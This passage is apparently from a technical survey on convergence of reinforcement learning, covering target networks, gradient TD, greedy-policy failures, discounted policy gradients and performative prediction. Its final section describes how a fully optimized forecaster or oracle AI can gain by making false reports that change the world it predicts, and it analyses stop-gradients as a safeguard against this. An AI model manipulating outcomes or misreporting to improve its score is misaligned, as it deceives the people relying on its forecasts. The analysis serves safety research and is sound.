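Estimating zero everywhere would give an error of 9.5. The weakest penalty in the table stabilizes training, but its error is more than twice that. Che and colleagues cite Manek and Kolter (2022) for the same warning, that a regularized fixed point can be less accurate than weights of zero. A value of η near 0.37 works very well here, but it can't be identified from the TD errors. Finding it would require comparing the estimates with returns from the policy under evaluation, which off-policy data may not contain.

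*Periodic Regularized Q-Learning* (2026) credits Lim and Lee (2024) with proving that regularized Q-learning converges without a target network or a projection. The penalty in the previous section's mean-field result has the same drawback.

Penalizing the distance between the current weights or predictions and those of a lagged copy avoids the bias that comes from pulling the weights toward zero. This penalty is zero when the current network and the copy agree, so every TD fixed point remains a fixed point. *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (2021) applies the penalty to the predictions and computes the targets with the current network. In its experiments, which include Atari games, this method replaced target networks without loss of performance, even when the penalty's strength was not tuned.

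Fellows and colleagues combine such a penalty with a target network and argue that suitable settings can always make training converge. The one-weight example with feature +2 is a counterexample. If the modified update is cθ − hw, h must be positive for the regression on frozen targets to converge. For the penalty to vanish when θ = w, c − h must stay at 0.98, its value under TD. A complete refit therefore multiplies the weight by c/h, which is always greater than 1, and taking fewer steps also increases the weight. The determinant test applies to these penalties for the same reason, so they cannot stabilize training if the determinant of A is negative.

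### Gradient TD

Gradient TD methods do not depend on the sign of A, because they descend an actual loss, the squared projected Bellman error, which is zero at the TD fixed point. Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues, in *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation*, a paper from 2009, give it for linear features as

J(w) = E[δx]ᵀ M_w⁻¹ E[δx]

where x is short for x(s), and x′ below for x(s′). Half the negative gradient is

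E[(x − γx′)xᵀ] u, with u = M_w⁻¹ E[δx]

This is again a product of averages, which caused the double-sampling problem for the residual gradient. Gradient TD solves it with a second set of weights. These are a running estimate of u, which the learner obtains by regressing the TD errors on the features:

u ← u + β(δ − x·u)x

Because u summarizes many earlier transitions, each new transition has to supply only the other factor. Two versions of the main update follow from rearranging the gradient:

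- GTD2: w ← w + α(x − γx′)(x·u)
- TDC: w ← w + αδx − αγx′(x·u)

TDC is the TD update plus a correction for the effect of w on the target, which the stop-gradient ignores. In the one-weight example with feature +2, where no target network can help, suppose u is fully fitted and the step size is 0.1. The TD part of the update increases the weight by 9.8% and the correction decreases it by 19.4%, so the weight shrinks by 9.6% per step.

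For a linear model, the average update is αAᵀM_w⁻¹(b − Aw). The matrix AᵀM_w⁻¹A is symmetric and, if A is invertible, has only positive eigenvalues, so convergence does not require on-policy data. The usual convergence theorem requires linearly independent features and shrinking step sizes, with α shrinking faster than β so that u adapts faster than w.

Gradient TD keeps any errors the fixed point has, as in Kolter's example. It can also converge slowly, because the update contains A twice. On Scherrer's chain, with α = 0.1 and u fully fitted, the error in w shrinks by only 0.16% per step. When A is close to singular, gradient TD converges slowly, and the fixed point it converges to is also likely to be unreliable.

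Maei and colleagues extended both algorithms to smooth nonlinear models, including suitable neural networks. The set of functions that such a model can represent is curved, so they project onto its tangent plane at the current parameters. This adds a term with second derivatives to the update, but the computation per step still grows only linearly with the number of parameters. They prove convergence with probability 1 when the parameters are kept within a bounded region. The limit may be only a local optimum of J, and if J is positive there, it is not a TD fixed point.

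Despite these guarantees, gradient TD has not become a standard method in deep reinforcement learning. Fellows and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of tuning the second step size and the extra variance the second set of weights can introduce.

### Deep value functions with and without target networks

Freezing targets slows learning even when it works, because the learner spends most of each cycle fitting outdated estimates. In Baird's example with a step size of 0.01, the average update with K = 100 reduces the slowest-shrinking error by about 2% every 100 steps. With K = 500, it reduces that error by about 1.1% every 500 steps, so convergence is roughly nine times slower.

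*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between stability and recency. Its method keeps the target network but emphasizes transitions on which the target and current networks' estimates closely agree. On the ten games of Atari-10, the method raised the median peak score by 38% and added less than 4% to the running time. The gain suggests that outdated targets slow learning considerably in standard methods.

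Researchers are also trying to remove the target network. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several attempts, including CrossQ, which relies on batch normalization (rescaling each unit's input using statistics from the current batch). The algorithm in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses target networks. It trains two value functions and computes its targets from the lower of their target networks' estimates.

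Theory is of limited help with this choice. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that convergence guarantees are usually proved after practitioners have shown that an algorithm works. For deep networks, Fellows and colleagues' condition requires bounds over a whole region of parameter space, which are hard to obtain during training. A practitioner who removes a target network therefore has to rely on the signs of divergence described in the previous section.

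### Comparing the remedies

The guarantees in the table are for linear value functions and a fixed policy.

| Remedy | When training converges | Effect on the fixed point | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target network | The eigenvalues of I − B_K A have magnitude below 1; large K works if complete refits converge | None | Outdated targets; K and α need joint tuning |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | η exceeds the size of the most negative real part of A's eigenvalues, and steps are small | Moves it, sometimes to worse predictions than zero weights | Bias, with no direct way to choose η |
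| Penalty on moving away from a lagged copy | Depends on the penalty and K; never if the determinant of A is negative | None | Another strength to tune; slower changes in the estimates |
| Gradient TD | A is invertible, features are linearly independent, and u adapts faster than w | None; with neural networks, training may also stop at other points | A second set of weights and a second step size; slow when A is nearly singular |

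## Checking what changes when the learner chooses its own actions

Most of the guarantees so far are for a learner that estimates the value of a fixed policy. When the learner also uses its estimates to choose actions, training changes both the policy being evaluated and the learner's data. This weakens the guarantees, but it does not make the agent short-sighted, even though the update is still a semi-gradient.

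### A semi-gradient does not shorten the horizon

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the episode, or wait and receive 10 after five steps. Q-learning updates its estimate of an action's value by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. As in TD(0), no gradient passes through the target.

Waiting leads through five more states, and the agent receives the 10 when it leaves the last one. Let all estimates start at zero, with γ = 0.99 and α = 1. The first time the agent tries waiting, the estimate for the last state becomes 10. The second time, the estimate for the state before it becomes 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and so on. After six tries, the estimate for waiting in the first state is 10 × 0.99⁵, or about 9.5, which is more than 1, so the agent waits. With γ = 0, the estimate for waiting stays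 at 0 and the agent takes the 1. The choice switches at γ ≈ 0.63, where 10γ⁵ = 1.

Both agents use the same stop-gradient, but with γ = 0.99 the value of the target still carries the delayed reward back, one state at a time. A learner that followed the full gradient would reach the same estimates here, because the problem is deterministic and each state has its own estimate. The horizon therefore depends on γ, and a stop-gradient in the training code is not evidence that an agent ignores the future.

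### Policies that jump

A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimate. Learners usually add some exploration, for example by using an ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε. Under either policy, a tiny change in two nearly equal estimates can switch the action the agent usually takes. The agent then visits different states, which changes the matrix A and the vector b in the average update α(b − Aw).

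*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) describes how, for linear Q-functions, the space of weights divides into regions, one for each greedy policy. A and b are constant within a region but jump at the boundaries. For example, if there is a single weight w and the average update is +1 for w ≤ 0 and −1 for w > 0, the update pushes w toward zero from either side but is not zero anywhere. With shrinking steps, w approaches zero while the policy keeps switching between the two policies whose regions meet there.

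Gopalan and Thoppe also ran a linear version of DQN, with replay and a target network, on a problem with two states and two actions. The features could represent the optimal values exactly, and all three runs started from the same weights, which gave an optimal greedy policy. One run returned to the optimal policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one ended up oscillating between two worse policies. Q-learning and its relative Sarsa converge to the optimal values under standard conditions when they keep a separate estimate for every state and action.

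Large networks also change policy quickly. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that when DQN trains on Atari games, a handful of updates changes the greedy action in a large fraction of states. They suggest that this may help the agent explore. Because of this churn, two checkpoints taken close together can behave differently in many states.

### Sarsa converges to a region

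Sarsa replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. It evaluates the policy that collects the data, so training is on-policy at each moment. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that Sarsa's weights converge to a bounded region with probability 1, though they can oscillate within it.

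The proof treats each episode as on-policy TD(0) for one policy, so the average update moves the weights toward that policy's fixed point. There are finitely many greedy policies, so all their fixed points lie within a bounded region. For example, suppose there is a single weight and two policies, whose fixed points are 2 and 5. Both policies' average updates lower a weight above 5 and raise a weight below 2. Between 2 and 5, the weight can move back and forth forever.

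The theorem requires a linear Q-function with linearly independent features, shrinking step sizes and a policy that changes only between episodes. Gordon also proved it for V(0), the state-value method that the backgammon program TD-Gammon made popular, although TD-Gammon used a nonlinear network. The region may be very large, and Gordon warns that the bound gives little reason to expect useful estimates. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) analyses a version that projects the weights into a chosen region, and shows how fast it converges to a much smaller region, provided the rewards are not too large.

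*Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) explains that convergence to a single point requires a policy that changes smoothly and slowly enough with the estimates. A softmax policy, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimates, can meet this condition if it responds weakly to differences between estimates. However, such a policy often takes actions with lower estimates.

Linear Q-learning can diverge when a fixed policy collects the data, but it converges to a bounded set when the data come from a suitable softmax policy based on the learner's own estimates, with some random exploration. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) credit Meyn (2024) with first proving that the weights stay bounded, and they add a rate of convergence.

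### Divergence with a greedy policy

Gordon's argument works only for a finite number of policies. With continuous actions there are infinitely many, and *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (Fairbank and Alonso, 2012) gives an example where training with a greedy policy fails. The agent starts at position 0 and makes two moves of any size. It receives a penalty of k times the square of each move, plus a penalty equal to the square of its final position, so the best policy is to stay at 0.

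After each move, the learner estimates the value of the new position with a parabola that has a fixed curvature and an adjustable slope at 0. The greedy moves depend on these slopes, w₁ and w₂. With the constants in the first example, the first move is 25w₁, so an error in w₁ changes the move by 25 times as much. The learner adjusts the slopes indirectly by training two weights, p₁ and p₂, with w₁ = 10p₁ + p₂ and w₂ = −p₁ − p₂, so each weight affects the estimates after both moves.

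Fairbank and Alonso first proved divergence for value-gradient learning, a relative of TD that fits the slope of the value function instead of its values. In this example, the errors in p₁ and p₂ spiral outward. If the learner trained w₁ and w₂ directly, both eigenvalues of its update would be negative and the errors would shrink to zero. The greedy policy therefore causes divergence here only when combined with shared weights.

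Fairbank and Alonso then ran TD with the same constants and some exploration noise, and it also moved away from the optimum. TD(0) ended in a cycle. TD(1)'s failure is more surprising, because its target is the complete observed return and contains no estimate. For a fixed policy, TD(1) is true gradient descent on the prediction error. With a greedy policy, the weights affect the return through the actions, so the target still depends on the weights, and the update ignores this dependence. The same results hold for Sarsa, because Fairbank and Alonso chose a Q-function that makes Sarsa's updates match TD's.

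One value-gradient method with a special weighting converges under a greedy policy if certain smoothness conditions hold. In this problem, its update passes the symmetry test.

### Convergence to the worst policy

Training can also converge smoothly to a bad policy. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give three small examples without random transitions or bootstrapping. The agent starts in state A. Going left leads to B and then D, and going right leads to C and then E. B and E share one estimate, and C and D share another. The learner evaluates its current policy as accurately as it can on the states the policy visits, then switches to the greedy policy and repeats.

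In all three examples, going left gives a total reward of 0 and going right gives 2. Only the order of the rewards differs:

| | Rewards on the left | Rewards on the right | Estimates for B and C after going left | Estimates for B and C after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0, −1, 1 | 0, −1, 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Switches forever |
| Second example | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 3, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Depends on the starting policy |
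| Third example | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends on the left |

In the third example, a learner that goes right correctly estimates C at 2 and E at 3. But B shares its estimate with E, so B also appears to be worth 3, and the learner switches to the left. There it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. C shares its estimate with D, so the right now appears to be worth −1 and the learner never returns. The estimates are exact for every state the current policy visits, but the greedy step also relies on the estimates for states it does not visit, which are wrong.

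Making the updates more gradual does not solve this. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods 30 times each, and all three consistently converged to the worse policy in the third example. Q-learning first moved toward the better policy, but its performance dropped suddenly as its estimates became more accurate. In the first example, the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right instead of oscillating. With exact evaluation, the two estimates are equal when the agent goes each way half the time, and this policy has an average return of 1.

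Young and Sutton also trained a DQN on three similar problems in which the states had different inputs. With four hidden units, it learned good policies in all three, though slowly in the third. With only two, it could not represent all the values at once. It still eventually found the better policy in every run of the second problem, but in the third, 23 of 30 runs usually preferred the worse policy and the other seven kept switching. A larger network can therefore help, but only if it can separate the states that matter.

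### The usual policy gradient

These failures come from choosing actions by their estimated values. A policy-gradient method instead adjusts the policy's parameters directly to make actions with high returns more likely. The basic form, which learns from complete returns, follows the gradient of the expected return, so the best policy that the parameters can represent is always a stationary point or a limit of the training. But most modern versions do not follow this gradient.

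For the discounted return from the start of an episode, the gradient is

E[ Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π is the policy and the sum is over the time steps t. Discounting enters twice. Q discounts later rewards relative to step t, and the outer factor γᵗ discounts step t relative to the start of the episode. At γ = 0.99, the outer factor is about 0.007 after 500 steps, so the agent would learn very slowly from the later parts of long episodes. The usual update leaves it out.

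*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, by Chris Nota and Philip Thomas, examined eight algorithms in a popular software library. All eight leave out the outer factor, and only one of the eight papers that introduced them mentions this.

Their counterexample, which they kept in a corrected version from October 2026, has two states. In the first, action a₁ leads to the second state and a₂ ends the episode. In the second, a₁ gives a reward of 1 and a₂ gives nothing, and the episode ends. The agent chooses a₁ with probability σ(θ₁) in the first state and σ(θ₂) in the second, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The usual update then has the components

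F₁ = γ σ′(θ₁) σ(θ₂) and F₂ = σ(θ₁) σ′(θ₂)

The true gradient of the discounted return has an extra factor γ in the second component. The update fails the symmetry test, because the derivative of F₂ with respect to θ₁ exceeds that of F₁ with respect to θ₂ by

(1 − γ) σ′(θ₁) σ′(θ₂)

This gap is positive for every γ below 1 and every parameter setting, so no function has this update as its gradient, even in a small neighbourhood. The gap shrinks as γ approaches 1, and is 0.0006 at γ = 0.99 and θ₁ = θ₂ = 0.

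The October 2026 version also limits the claim to the average on-policy update with exact action values, summed over each episode. The claim does not cover methods that replay old data, rescale the gradient or reward randomness in the policy. PPO, a widely used method, follows the gradient of a substitute objective while it trains on a fixed batch of data. This is compatible with the result because the batch changes as soon as the new policy collects data.

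### A short-horizon learner with the worst return

Each parameter in the two-state example belongs to a single state, and the update still makes a₁ more likely in both states, as it should. A second example from Nota and Thomas shows how the missing factor can do serious harm. The discount factor is 0, and one parameter sets the probability p of choosing a₁ in every state. The rewards are:

| | Action a₁ | Action a₂ |
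|---|---|---|
| First state | 1 | −1 |
| Second state | −2, followed by 100 | 2, followed by −100 |

The agent visits both states in every episode, and its later actions do not affect the reward of 100 or −100. With γ = 0, the discounted return is the first reward, which averages 2p − 1. The undiscounted return averages 198p − 99. Always choosing a₁ therefore maximizes both objectives.

The true gradient of the discounted return gives the second state no weight, because that state's outer factor is 0, but the usual update weights both states equally. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p), since a₁ gives 2 more than a₂ there. The second contributes −4p(1 − p), since a₁ gives 4 less immediately. The sum, −2p(1 − p), is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so training drives p toward 0. The return then tends to the worst possible value on both objectives, which is −1 on the short-horizon objective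 and −99 on the long-horizon one.

This happens because the two states share a parameter. If each state had its own parameter, the same update would lead to a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the second. The short-horizon return would be 1, the best possible, and the long-horizon return would be −97, the ordinary result of ignoring the future. With a shared parameter, the second state's larger immediate stake outweighs the first state's, and the agent does badly even on the objective that its discount factor suggests.

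This update has only one parameter, so it passes the symmetry test, and failing that test can't be the cause here. The update is the gradient of 1 − 2p, the sum of the immediate rewards in the two states. Training therefore maximizes a function, but that function is neither of the returns a designer would normally have in mind. Sharing parameters is also normal in practice, since every neural network does it and an agent that cannot tell two states apart has to. Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 or higher if episodes are long enough.

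Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, shows exactly what the update leaves out. For any γ, the undiscounted return J can be written as

J = Σ d(s) V(s)

where V(s) is the discounted value of state s. The weight d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus 1 − γ times the expected number of later visits. The full gradient differentiates both factors, but the usual update differentiates only V. It is therefore a semi-gradient of the undiscounted return, and the blocked influence is the policy's effect on which states the agent visits. In the example, the full gradient is 198p(1 − p). The update keeps −2p(1 − p) and drops 200p(1 − p), which is the effect of p on whether the agent later receives 100 or −100.

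The policy affects d only through the term with the factor 1 − γ, so the error is at most proportional to 1 − γ. Nota proves that if γ rises to 1 during training, and 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast as the step size, the update again has the usual guarantees of gradient ascent on the undiscounted return.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give further evidence that sharing parameters across states is the problem. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, they prove that the usual update converges to the best discounted return if each state has its own parameters, every state can be a starting state, and the updates are exact. But sharing does not always do harm. In their tests with neural networks on three small tasks, leaving out the outer factor often sped up learning at lower discount factors, and the difference generally shrank as γ approached 1.

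### Environments that respond to the policy

So far, the environment has responded only to the agent's actions. Other people and systems may also respond to what they expect the agent to do. If human drivers know that a type of self-driving car is always cautious, they may cut in front of it more often, which makes caution less useful. An experiment in which each car drove cautiously on random days would miss this effect, because the other drivers would not know which style to expect.

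*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies such cases by letting rewards and transitions depend directly on the policy. "Newcomblike" refers to Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which an agent can take either a closed box or both that box and a second one whose contents it can see. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

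In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the agent's policy takes only the closed box with probability x and otherwise takes both boxes. The closed box contains 10 with probability x and is otherwise empty, and the second box contains 5. Taking only the closed box returns 10x on average and taking both returns 10x + 5, so for any fixed policy, taking both is better by 5. But the policy's average return is 5 + 5x, so the best policy always takes only the closed box and receives 10.

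A value-based learner ends up taking both boxes and receives 5. It estimates what each action is worth under its current policy and moves toward the better one, without accounting for how changing its policy will affect the predictor. The derivative of the return with respect to x is 5, the sum of −5 from the difference between the actions and +10 from the effect on the prediction. The learner responds only to the −5. A policy-gradient update from sampled rewards would also omit the +10.

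Bell and colleagues prove more generally that, under two conditions, a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. The learner's estimates must become accurate whenever its policy converges, and in the limit it must take only the actions with the highest estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa with separate estimates meet the accuracy condition if they keep exploring and use suitable step sizes, and if the environment responds continuously to the policy. The next section covers the forecasting counterpart, a performatively stable prediction.

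This makes the end point predictable, but it can reduce the learner's reward. The learner forgoes a reward that it could obtain only by changing what others predict about it, which resembles what alignment researchers want when they block an influence. Other designs do pursue that reward. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares policies by their worst-case expected reward and finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

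A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, another decision puzzle, the agent chooses between two cities and Death goes to the one it expects the agent to choose. The agent receives 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The city the agent is more likely to choose is the worse choice, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also optimal. An ε-greedy learner whose exploration fades cannot converge to this policy, because it strongly favours one city at every moment. Since it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, it does not converge at all.

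A softmax learner can randomize between actions. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which the agent still receives 5 if it meets Death in Aleppo. The ratifiable policy in this variant chooses Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it when its randomness decreased slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, in which such a learner almost surely never converges. The problem's only ratifiable policy gives the three actions equal probability, and near that policy, learning pushes the probabilities further apart.

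Even the long-run share of each action may never settle. Bell and colleagues prove that if the shares converge for a learner that nearly always takes its highest-valued action in a single-state problem, all actions with a positive share must be equally good when each is played all the time. Rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities meets this condition, because always playing the same move leads to a draw. In the paper's version, a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. An ε-greedy learner cycled through the moves in all five plotted runs, and each cycle took longer than the last. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the shares never converge, but have not proved it. In such an environment, a long stretch of stable behaviour does not show that learning has finished.

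## Predicting what a stop-gradient does to a forecaster that affects the world

A public forecast can change the event it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank failure makes depositors withdraw their money. When we train the forecaster, the gradient of its score can include this effect, or a stop-gradient can exclude it. In the simplest cases, we can calculate exactly which forecasts each kind of training produces.

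### A score with two arguments

The analysis behind the proposal comes from Demski's *Partial Agency*, which starts from the Nash equilibrium of game theory. Write an agent's payoff as R(x, y), where x is the strategy the agent plays and y is the strategy the other players expect and respond to. In equilibrium the two are the same, but the agent optimizes only through the first argument:

x\* maximizes R(x, x\*) over x

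An agent that optimized through both arguments would maximize R(x, x) instead. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver known to always go straight would win, because opponents would swerve. An equilibrium player takes its opponents' behaviour as given, so it does not account for this advantage.

Demski argues that ordinary supervised learning has the same structure. Suppose a network answers a series of questions, and a slightly worse answer now would make the next question much easier. The gradient from the next question reinforces whatever produced the answer to that question, but not the earlier answer that made it easy. The gradient from the current question discourages the worse answer. Demski calls the quality of a single answer the "legitimate" channel and its influence on other questions the "illegitimate" one.

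Manipulation could still persist if the same parts of the network both produced and exploited it. Demski considers this fragile, because other parts could also learn to give the easy answer, and they would share the benefit without the disadvantage of producing the manipulation. The essay leaves open whether this argument can be formalized, but later work formalizes it for forecasts of a single event.

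### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of forecast and outcome. With squared error, a forecaster who gives an event probability p has a loss of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If the event's actual probability is q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the error of the forecast. The second is the variance of the event, which is largest at q = ½ and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecaster cannot affect q, the best forecast is p = q. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting is always optimal in this case, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models are both strictly proper.

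This guarantee depends on q being fixed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that a 1956 paper stated this assumption. To drop the assumption, let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster announces p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is correct once people have heard it. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists.

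### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the general case of a model whose deployment changes the data. They use a risk with two arguments. For our forecaster it is

R(θ, w) = (w − f(θ))² + f(θ)(1 − f(θ))

where θ is the forecast people hear and w is the forecast being scored. A forecast p is performatively stable if w = p minimizes R(p, w), with the world that p produces held fixed. It is performatively optimal if it minimizes R(p, p), where both arguments change together. In game theory, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, match stability to Nash equilibrium. They match optimality to Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and anticipates the other's response.

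Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. With the world held fixed at f(p), the unique best forecast is f(p), so p is stable only if it equals f(p). Treutlein and Hudson used this in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* to analyse an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions about the world. With a stop-gradient on f(p), training improves the forecast for the world as it is, so it can converge only where the forecast is already right.

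Machine-learning researchers often prefer the optimal solution because its loss is lower. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) optimizes the full risk directly because stable models can be far from optimal. But a powerful forecaster may achieve part of that lower loss by changing the world. Stability is also easier to audit. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that one can certify a stable model from the data it produces, while certifying an optimal model requires comparing it with every alternative, each evaluated in the world it would produce.

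### A forecast that pays for being wrong

Suppose a forecaster predicts that a bank will fail with probability p, and the bank's actual probability of failure is then f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p. The chance of failure is 10% if the forecast is 0 and 70% if the forecast is 1.

With a stop-gradient, each average step moves the forecast part of the way from p toward f(p). Complete refits that start at 0 give 0.1, then 0.16, then 0.196, and so on toward 0.25, the only fixed point. The full objective is

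R(p, p) = 0.10 + 0.40p − 0.20p²

which increases all the way from p = 0 to p = 1. A full optimizer therefore reports 0.

| | Stop-gradient | Full optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.25 | 0 |
| Probability that the bank fails | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Squared error of the forecast | 0 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the event | 0.1875 | 0.09 |
| Expected loss | 0.1875 | 0.10 |

The false report adds 0.01 to the expected loss through inaccuracy but lowers it by 0.0975 through reduced variance, because a bank that rarely fails is easier to forecast. The stop-gradient learner does not get this reduction. If it starts at 0, its expected loss rises from 0.10 to 0.1875 during successful training, so here too a rising loss curve does not mean that training has failed.

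The full optimizer makes the bank safer here only because safety is the more predictable outcome. If f(p) were 0.3 + 0.6p, the full optimizer would report 1, and the bank would fail with probability 0.9. The stop-gradient learner would settle at 0.75, which is the correct probability of failure given that report.

The two derivatives show where the incentive comes from:

- with a stop-gradient: 2(p − f(p))
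- without it: 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

The extra term is f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) is the effect of the forecast on the event's probability and 1 − 2p is the effect of that probability on the loss. The shared term is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the extra term is also zero. This requires that the forecast have no local effect, f′(p) = 0, or that p be exactly ½.

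### How large the errors can be

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error, there is a world whose only fixed point scores worse than another report. If f is drawn at random from a suitable family of smooth functions, the probability that an interior fixed point is optimal is zero. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already found that proper rules can reward manipulation in a model of binary forecasts, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in that model.

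The error is small if the influence is weak. Under squared error, an optimal report p for a single event differs from the event's actual probability by at most L·|p − ½|, where L is the largest absolute slope of f. With L = 0.05, the error is at most 0.025. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly generated linear responses. In 948 cases, the average distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.100, and a quarter of the cases exceeded 0.138. Because the responses were random, these figures do not estimate how strongly real forecasts affect the world.

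A designer could change the scoring rule instead of using a stop-gradient. Logarithmic loss does not solve the problem in the bank example, where a full optimizer reports about 0.047 when the actual probability is 0.128. For a single event, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules keep the error as small as desired if the designer knows a bound on L. But these rules weight errors very unevenly. For L = 0.6 and an error bound of 0.01, their construction penalizes a small misreport near ⅔ about 1,200 times as heavily as one near ½. They prove that any rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given L.

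With a stop-gradient, the choice of scoring rule matters much less. For a single event and a smooth strictly proper rule, the update is (f(p) − p) times a positive number that depends on the rule. Changing the rule therefore changes how fast the forecaster learns, but not the direction of learning or the fixed points. With small steps, a forecaster on average reaches the same fixed point under squared error as under logarithmic loss.

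### The fixed point can depend on the start

Now suppose the public reacts more strongly, with f(p) = 1.5p − 0.25, clipped to stay between 0 and 1. The fixed points are 0, ½ and 1. Where f is not clipped, each complete refit multiplies the forecast's distance from ½ by 1.5. A forecast that starts at 0.49 falls to 0.485, then 0.4775, and reaches 0 at the tenth refit. One that starts at 0.51 reaches 1 just as quickly. Taking small steps instead of complete refits also leads these forecasts to 0 and 1.

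Both learners finish with correct forecasts and zero loss, but the bank survives in one world and fails in the other. Someone who knew only that training would find a fixed point could predict that the forecast would be correct, but not whether the bank would fail. The stop-gradient doesn't change the end points in this example, because descent on the full objective also leads to 0 from below ½ and to 1 from above it.

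With small steps, a fixed point attracts nearby forecasts if the slope of f there is below 1 and repels them if it is above 1. An overseer who knew f could therefore work out where each starting forecast leads. But this calculation uses only the average update, so it may not hold near a boundary. At p = 0.49 with a step that closes 1% of the gap, the average change is −0.00005, while a single observed outcome moves the forecast by about 0.005, a hundred times as much, so chance could easily carry the learner across ½.

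The difference between the two kinds of training appears again when the possible worlds are not equally predictable. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a bank run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. A stop-gradient learner therefore settles at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above. A full optimizer that uses squared error and searches the whole range reports 1 wherever it starts. The run then happens with probability 0.946, and the expected loss is 0.054, compared with a minimum of about 0.078 near the low end.

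Even a full optimizer restricted to honest reports, which are fixed points, would prefer some to others. Under a strictly proper rule, a fixed point that lies between two others never has the best score. A stop-gradient learner does not choose its fixed point for its score, and Treutlein and Hudson give this, along with the learner's accuracy, as a reason to prefer it. They still regard forecasts about things the AI cannot influence as safest. An oracle with a stop-gradient might optimize outcomes to find a fixed point, and this could have bad consequences.

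### Self-defeating forecasts

Some forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. A warning of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere, and a warning of an epidemic leads to measures against it. Let f(p) = 1.1 − 1.2p, again clipped between 0 and 1. The only fixed point is ½, and the slope there is −1.2.

A complete refit multiplies the distance from ½ by −1.2, so the forecast overshoots further each time. Starting from 0.6, it moves to 0.38, then 0.644, then about 0.327. From the ninth refit on, it alternates between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every time. A partial step that closes a fraction α of the gap between the current forecast and the refitted one multiplies the distance by 1 − 2.2α. With α = 0.1 the factor is 0.78, and the forecast converges, as it does for any positive α below about 0.91. For the same reason, fitting longer to frozen targets can make TD learning diverge when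 it would otherwise converge.

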